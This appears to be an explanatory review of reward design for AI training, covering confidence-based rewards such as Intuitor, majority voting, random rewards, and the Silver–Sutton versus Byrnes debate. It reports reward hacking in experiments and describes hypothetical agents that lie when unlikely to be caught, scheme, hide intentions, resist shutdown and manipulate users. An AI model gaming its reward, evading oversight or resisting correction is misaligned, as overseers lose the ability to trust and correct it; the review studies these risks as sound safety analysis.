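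Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The rubric's designer also has to know which criteria the judge can check. Any language model can check whether an answer contains the words "ligament laxity", but detecting a false statement elsewhere in the same answer requires some medical knowledge.

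## Intuitor: a language model rewarded for its own confidence

Intuitor, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a language model for being confident while it writes an answer. It needs no correct answers, tests, rubric or judge. On maths problems, it worked almost as well as training on correct answers. In later experiments, accuracy rose briefly and then fell, in one case to zero, while the model's confidence kept rising.

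### Measuring confidence

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An undecided model spreads the probability widely, and a confident one puts nearly all of it on a single token. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from equal, averaged over the answer:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \ln\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)}.$$

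Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

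$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With equal probabilities it is 0, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 1.61. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. The model earns 0.51 whether the likelier token continues a sound calculation or a false one.

Intuitor uses this number as the score in group-relative training, with seven answers to each problem.

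### Close to an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared Intuitor with training on the correct answers and with training on whichever answer the model gave most often. These are the results for the larger model, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Most frequent answers | Intuitor |
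|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Intuitor did slightly worse on maths but much better on code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole answer, not just the result. The trained model often reasoned in words before writing code.

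The smaller model's score on school maths rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Much of this gain can't have come from better maths, because before this training the model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After only ten updates, the larger model scored 81.1% on school maths and 61.8% on competition maths, both a little higher than its final scores.

In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model measured the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy assigned that text very high self-certainty, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a reward updated along with the model resists exploitation.

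### Low entropy and majority votes

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reward concentrated probabilities, but they use *entropy*, another measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is minus the average entropy over the answer.

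They mostly trained and tested on the same questions, without using the answers in training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. A reward only for putting the answer in the required format raised it to 15.6%, so better formatting explains only part of the gain. On school maths, the format reward did as well as the reward for low entropy.

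Agreement between answers can also serve as a reward. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers an unlabelled test question many times and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. If five of eight attempts give the answer 12, two give 10 and one gives 7, the five receive 1 and the other three receive 0. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays.

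### Sharpening what the model already knows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority reward does over many updates. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If training on that fixed reward ran to completion, the share would become

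$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a share of 40% would grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update raises the share by less, but as long as the same answer keeps the largest share, that share approaches 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. He et al. call this *sharpening* and extend the analysis to self-certainty and entropy.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy a good deal. Suppose a test has ten problems. On six of them the correct answer leads with 60% of attempts, and on the other four a wrong answer leads and only 20% of attempts are correct. The model's accuracy is

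$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 44\%.$$

After complete sharpening, the model always gets the six problems right and the other four wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. If the correct answer were the most likely one on only three problems, accuracy would fall from 32% to 30%. The reward therefore helps if the model's most likely answers are right often enough, but it never corrects one that is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gets a larger share of the next vote.

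He and colleagues also used an entropy reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. For only three problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. For the other 22, it raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Rewarding confidence is nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity, which encourages an agent to reach what it can't yet predict. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that exploration methods mostly increase entropy, while their method reduces it. A curious agent may waste time on random noise, but it also finds new parts of its environment. A model rewarded for confidence has no incentive to try an approach it is unsure of.

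### Twenty steps up, then down

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the same MATH problems, using self-certainty and two versions of the entropy reward. Accuracy generally rose for about the first 20 updates and then declined, eventually below where it had started. To see what had improved, they sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the 500 test problems:

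| Updates | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Zhang and colleagues give a total of 235 for 40 updates, but their separate counts add up to 261, so they appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.

The higher score at 20 updates thus came entirely from formatting. The model solved no more problems than before, but it put nearly all its correct answers where the grading program checked for them. By 40 updates it was solving about 30 fewer.

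Zhang and colleagues connect the decline to words like "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders. The model's confidence tends to be low when it writes them, so a reward for confidence discourages them. They became less than half as frequent in Qwen2.5-3B's answers. At first, using fewer of them helped the model reach an answer before it ran out of space, but later it settled too quickly on wrong answers.

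The results also depended on the starting model. Versions already trained to follow instructions improved little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the weights of an untuned model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned model improved significantly, while a mixture with 20% hardly improved. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on a large amount of mathematics, was an exception and kept improving.

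*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple constructed example to show how one reward can produce both the rise and the fall in accuracy. Before training, the model gives a hesitant wrong answer 80% of the time, a fairly confident correct answer 19% of the time and a very confident wrong answer 1% of the time. Training on self-certainty first moves probability away from the hesitant answer, and the correct one rises to about 52%. Probability then shifts to the very confident wrong answer, and the correct one falls towards zero. The example leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model, which might slow these changes.

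Something similar happened with Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to 0%. Updating the scorer along with the policy had prevented the trick with the appended problem, but it did not prevent this collapse.

One problem required the proper divisors of 284. Late in training, the model worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its self-certainty was 101.6 for this answer and 93.7 for the correct answer it gave earlier in training.

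### Rewards from a coin toss

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded and 27.1 when answers that matched the majority vote were rewarded. Rewarding only answers that matched a popular wrong one raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

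Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. This shift can explain only part of the gain, because if those accuracy rates stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would score 60.9%, about 11.5 points more than at the start.

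The model may also have been trained on the test problems. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B can fill in the rest of the text for 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first part, while Llama3.1-8B can do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards act mainly by changing the model's entropy.

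Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after it began a more specialised stage, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier version gained 2.9. Results varied widely between runs. With answers from the earlier version, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%.

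They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. So even without real problems to solve, training can bring out an ability the model already has.

A gain from rewarding confidence is therefore weak evidence that confidence was a good guide, unless the experiment includes a random reward for comparison. Prabhudesai and colleagues did include one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over their five tests:

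| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct format | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Low entropy | 57.7% |

Random rewards account for about half of Intuitor's gain and a third of the gain from low entropy. The rest may well reflect useful information in the model's confidence, at least for this model. Zhao and colleagues also report gains for Intuitor on Llama and OLMo models, and in their set-up random rewards led to collapse. But Shao and colleagues found that test-time reinforcement learning often did not improve models outside the Qwen family. In an online critique of such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose another minimum standard, that a trained model should beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

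### Confidence throughout the answer

Lu and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble was the average. An answer can have high self-certainty overall because the model is extremely sure of some tokens, even if it is unsure of others. Their method, *selective internal feedback* (SIF), compares answers at every level of certainty:

1. It sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and averages self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
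2. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. An answer receives 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, and skips a problem if all the remaining answers have the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 maths and science tests after training on MATH. The SIF column shows results for the final version of the model. For the other methods, Lu and colleagues used the version with the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

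| Model | Before | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models, but not for Llama. Random rewards can also improve Qwen models, so a random-reward control would have made the Qwen result more convincing.

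The evidence that SIF slows the decline is stronger. Between the middle and end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell by 4 points with SIF and by 44 with Intuitor. Using fewer answers did not by itself have this effect. When Lu and colleagues kept Intuitor's reward and discarded 40% of answers at random, accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 75.9% to 6.1%, when the two most confident answers received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

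### How far such training scales

Lu and colleagues trained for only 115 updates, about one pass through the problems. In much longer runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with five different confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, and with tuned settings neither collapsed during the first pass. Even the most stable settings in these runs led to collapse after about 1,000 updates, or four passes, so SIF's stability over a single pass doesn't show that it would avoid an eventual collapse.

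The other rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. One was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token makes that product smaller, so the model learned to write very short answers. The two entropy rewards used an average over tokens, which the model lowered by repeating predictable text.

The model remained stable for 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. In the view of He and colleagues, a model can become sure of a few dozen answers without changing much else. This may help explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw large gains on instruction-tuned models, since their AIME set had 30 problems and their AMC set had 83.

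In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to these, yet its accuracy on two other competition sets improved. As with random rewards, the improvement can't have come from learning which answers were right.

He and colleagues also found that the timing of the collapse could help a developer choose a starting model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under the majority reward tended to gain more from later training on correct answers. A short trial run to measure this takes less than a fifth of the computation of full training. They say the method needs no correct answers, but they identify the collapse by checking when the majority rewards stop agreeing with rewards based on correct answers.

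### When confidence tracks the truth

Intuitor's designers supplied problems, a prompt and a reward formula that would be the same for law or medicine, without having to specify how to solve an equation or what a good proof looks like. But they had to assume that the model is more often right when it is confident. Whether that is true depends on the model and the subject. The assumption suits school maths because these models had already learned a lot of it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when the answer a model gives most often is reliable.

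The training reward kept rising after the assumption had failed, so researchers could not have detected the failure from the reward alone. They found the decline in accuracy by checking answers against a key, and they used the same key to choose when to stop training. A reward like this would be most useful in subjects without an answer key, but there a designer could not use either method.

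## The Era of Experience proposal: rewards drawn from measurements of the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, whereas Intuitor's reward came from inside the model. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed the 1990 bonus for actions an agent has neglected. Their chapter sketches how future agents might learn and reports no experiments, so the debate is mostly about what an agent trained this way would do.

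### Consequences instead of opinions

A person or a language model usually rates an exercise plan before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". They argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for a good strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate.

A *grounded* reward measures what happened after the agent acted. People can supply one if they report an effect of the action. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who predicts from the recipe that the cake will taste good is prejudging it. Other examples in the chapter are carbon dioxide levels, for an agent meant to reduce global warming, and tensile strength in a simulator, for one that designs materials.

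Silver and Sutton think that even one such measurement might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since reaching a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. But an agent with one fixed measurement as its reward would be hard to direct towards whatever its users want, so they suggest letting a neural network choose the measurements:

1. The user states a goal in words, such as "improve my fitness".
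2. The network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. For this goal, the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.
3. The agent learns to increase this reward over months or years. It may also learn to predict how the user's heart rate would change if it recommended a gym or a health podcast.
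4. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network's choice of measurements.

In a simplified version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ with weights $w$:

$$r_w(t) = \sum_i w_i\, m_i(t), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_w(t)\Bigr], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w \; U(\pi_w).$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that the agent learns from the weights $w$, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with that policy. The agent optimises the measurements using weights that are themselves optimised from the user's feedback.

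This is close to the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as the score. Silver and Sutton refer to early work by Singh and Barto on intrinsic rewards. But Singh and colleagues could test every reward on new agents in a simulated grid, while a health assistant would test its rewards on the user, who would bear the effects of bad ones.

This approach is attractive because the user doesn't need to know how to reach the goal. Someone who wants to learn Spanish may not know whether to practise grammar or conversation, but the agent can find out from the exam results. The agent also needs little feedback from the user. If a fitness tracker takes a reading every minute and the user gives one rating a month, the agent has about 43,000 readings for every rating.

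### A choice among dangerous rewards

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience in this way. He works on the safety of such agents and thinks the proposed rewards would make them indifferent to whether people live or die.

His argument starts with the individual measurements. If the reward depends on the steps that a tracker registers, the agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. Suppose the user walks 8,000 steps a day and the shaker registers two steps per second. The tracker then records 172,800 steps a day, so the shaker earns more reward from this measurement than walking does, whatever positive weight the network gives to steps. If the network ignores steps and uses sleep instead, the agent can drug the user. A capable agent could also force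 the user to exercise and prevent them from turning the agent off.

Longer-term goals give the agent a reason to gather resources. An agent that has five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money to hire tutors, and bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

Byrnes argues that the user's feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can influence that too. If people's happiness raises the reward and their distress lowers it, the agent can increase its reward by forcing people to appear happy.

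In the last step, Byrnes pictures a user with a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a small network that learns from the button presses how to weight 100 measurements. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights produces a dangerous agent, a better way to choose among them doesn't help.

The conclusion follows if every reward in the set is dangerous, but Byrnes supports this premise with examples, not a proof. The conclusion also depends on what the agent can do. A program that can only send messages can't attach anything to a paint shaker, though it could still mislead the user. Byrnes has in mind an agent that can make and carry out long plans in the world. He admits that he may have misunderstood the brief description of the network, but he thinks any learned part of the reward would change how an agent exploits the reward without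 preventing exploitation. The experiments with rubrics support a weaker version of this claim, since the models in them learned to exploit the errors of a language model that computed their reward.

### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton accept that the agents they propose would increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene if an agent acts on its own for long periods, and an agent that doesn't learn from human thinking may be harder to understand.

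Silver and Sutton's main answer to the risk of a bad reward is that people can correct it gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton expect that signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened, much as people adjust the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system. They add that gradual correction doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also point out that experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow an AI that is trying to improve itself.

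Byrnes agrees that correction works today. If a boat goes round in circles, its designers can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent that aims at something its designers don't want would then treat being switched off as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether people would notice a bad reward while they could still change it. Neither side offers an experiment on this. Rewarding only the next hour's results would give the agent less reason to gather resources, but Byrnes notes that it would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

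### Learning not to get caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes extends his objection to nearly all the rewards in use. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. Examples include game scores, heart rates and the output of a reward model that reads a language model's answer.

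Such a reward can penalise a lie only if someone or something detects it. Suppose an agent earns 0 for honest work, 1 for a lie that nobody notices and −10 for one that its supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches half of all lies, the average lie earns

$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4.5,$$

so the agent should learn not to lie indiscriminately. But if it can recognise occasions when the risk is only 1%, a lie on those occasions earns

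$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.89.$$

The agent's best policy is to lie whenever the chance of being caught is below 1 in 11. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Byrnes concludes that the agent will learn to avoid getting caught, and that a very capable one would go on to *scheme*, which means acting cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control.

One possible remedy is to set traps that give the agent a seemingly safe opportunity to misbehave and penalize it for taking the opportunity. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail but still wants to get out, and will leave if the guards later disappear and the door is open.

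A commenter on the post objected that supervisors don't have to catch everything, as long as the agent can't exploit their mistakes systematically. AI assistants could help with this as agents become more capable. The commenter also argued that secretly gaining power helps the agent only if the benefit comes within the period that the reward covers, which is currently short. Byrnes revised his post to allow that assistants might limit the problem, but he still expects the agent to learn the wrong lesson from some undetected violations. The commenter thought the argument supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed", which seems right because the prediction rests on analogies.

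Byrnes counts curiosity as an exception to his definition of behaviourist rewards, because a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already learned. If two agents enter the same room in the same way, the one whose network predicts the room less accurately earns a larger bonus. Intuitor's reward isn't behaviourist by this definition either, because it depends on the model's internal probabilities.

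But an exception to the definition isn't necessarily safer. Byrnes says that curiosity makes alignment harder and that his pessimistic argument also applies to it. A novelty bonus doesn't measure whether the agent was honest. He wants a reward that responds to an agent's thoughts about other people, as he believes human compassion does. A person can feel bad about harming a friend even if nobody will find out. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the brain produces this feeling but no reward function. Another commenter suggested that an agent might learn to fake whatever internal signal such a reward used, and Byrnes partly agreed.

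### A correct reward and a different aim

Even a reward without loopholes doesn't determine what the agent will aim for. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trains on a correct reward, then competently pursues a different goal when its surroundings change. Researchers have tested this prediction directly in experiments, unlike the other predictions about Era of Experience agents.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

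The reward was correct, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent earned the same 10 whether it aimed for the coin or for the end of the level. Training changes an agent only in response to the rewards it receives, and those rewards didn't favour the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever aim is easier to learn.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same problem in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow it. These are some of the results from the two papers:

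| Task | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
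| Visit spheres in order | Partner knows the order | Partner uses a wrong order | Followed the partner and kept losing reward |

In the last test, the agent could observe that it was losing reward but carried on. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues don't count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competently.

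More varied training can help. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another method, which kept learning from observations of the new levels, without any rewards from them, and produced an agent that went for the coin.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues bears on whether trial and error can correct an agent in time. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees in a grid world, where they grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The reward was correct, because leaving enough trees standing earned the most over time. The agent learned continuously, and its world was never reset. Early on, it chopped so rarely that chopping faster always increased its reward. It then cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop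 sustainably. In another version, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

This example shows that continual learning on a correct reward can come too late to prevent a loss. It doesn't show how often this would happen with real assistants, because the world was tiny and the agent had no users to warn it. Byrnes expects the same problem in agents that plan, because they choose between plans using their own learned estimates of future reward. The actual reward can correct an estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be too late if the agent planned to copy itself to another computer.

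### Does an agent want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that it is usually a mistake to think an agent's real aim is a high reward, an impression Byrnes's examples can give. He describes a reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests something pleasant.

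In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing information about rubbish, which strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and throw it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. If it pressed the button itself, the updates would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. A robot that aims to clear up rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it.

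Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return eventually, but Turner points out that the proofs don't apply to an agent that can't safely try everything. He compares such an agent to people, who can avoid a drug all their lives even though taking it would be extremely rewarding. He limits the argument to algorithms such as PPO that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan, so the argument may apply less well to those agents.

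Turner also acknowledges that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because thinking about how to earn reward may help with all of them, while knowing how to recognise rubbish helps with only one. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026), such thinking comes to dominate when the tasks are diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions early signs of similar motivations in real AI systems. An assistant that learns from thousands of users' goals would have very diverse training, so Turner's conclusion is less secure for it than for a robot with one job.

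Byrnes's argument doesn't depend much on this disagreement. He says an agent could gain from escaping control whether it wants to write a good scientific paper or only to impress the people who grade it. Turner's view still leaves designers with a problem, because a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee a good aim if the agent doesn't adopt the reward as its aim. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking a reward will strengthen.

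### Rewards from written principles

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also expects trouble because programmers write rewards for reinforcement learning in code rather than ordinary language. Some commenters reply that developers of language models already use ordinary language when they have another model give rewards based on a constitution, as Anthropic did. These commenters think the same questions arise there, including what the reward favours and how the trained model will behave in new situations.

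Byrnes treats the language models of 2025 as a separate case because he thinks they got most of their abilities and habits from imitating human text, so a model that seemed kind was probably not hiding indifference. He thinks his argument would apply to later models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. One commenter thinks rewards play a larger part even in existing models, because imitation makes many kinds of behaviour possible and training on rewards selects among them. If that is right, the wording of a constitution and the choice of model that reads it already matter a great deal.

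### Measuring what is good for someone

Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user needs to know only what they want, but the designer must know which measurements stand for it or trust a network to find them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Most of the proposal's measurements are of the second kind. A low resting heart rate usually goes with good health, but a drug can lower it without improving fitness. Feedback can correct the choice of measurement only if the user notices a problem.

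The designer also has to predict what the agent will learn from those measurements. If better exam results always go with better Spanish during training, the agent may learn either to teach Spanish or to prepare people for exams, and it will get the same reward either way. Langosco and colleagues distinguished two such aims in CoinRun by moving the coin. To do the same for a Spanish tutor, the designer would need students whose exam results don't match their ability to hold a conversation, and a way to measure that ability.
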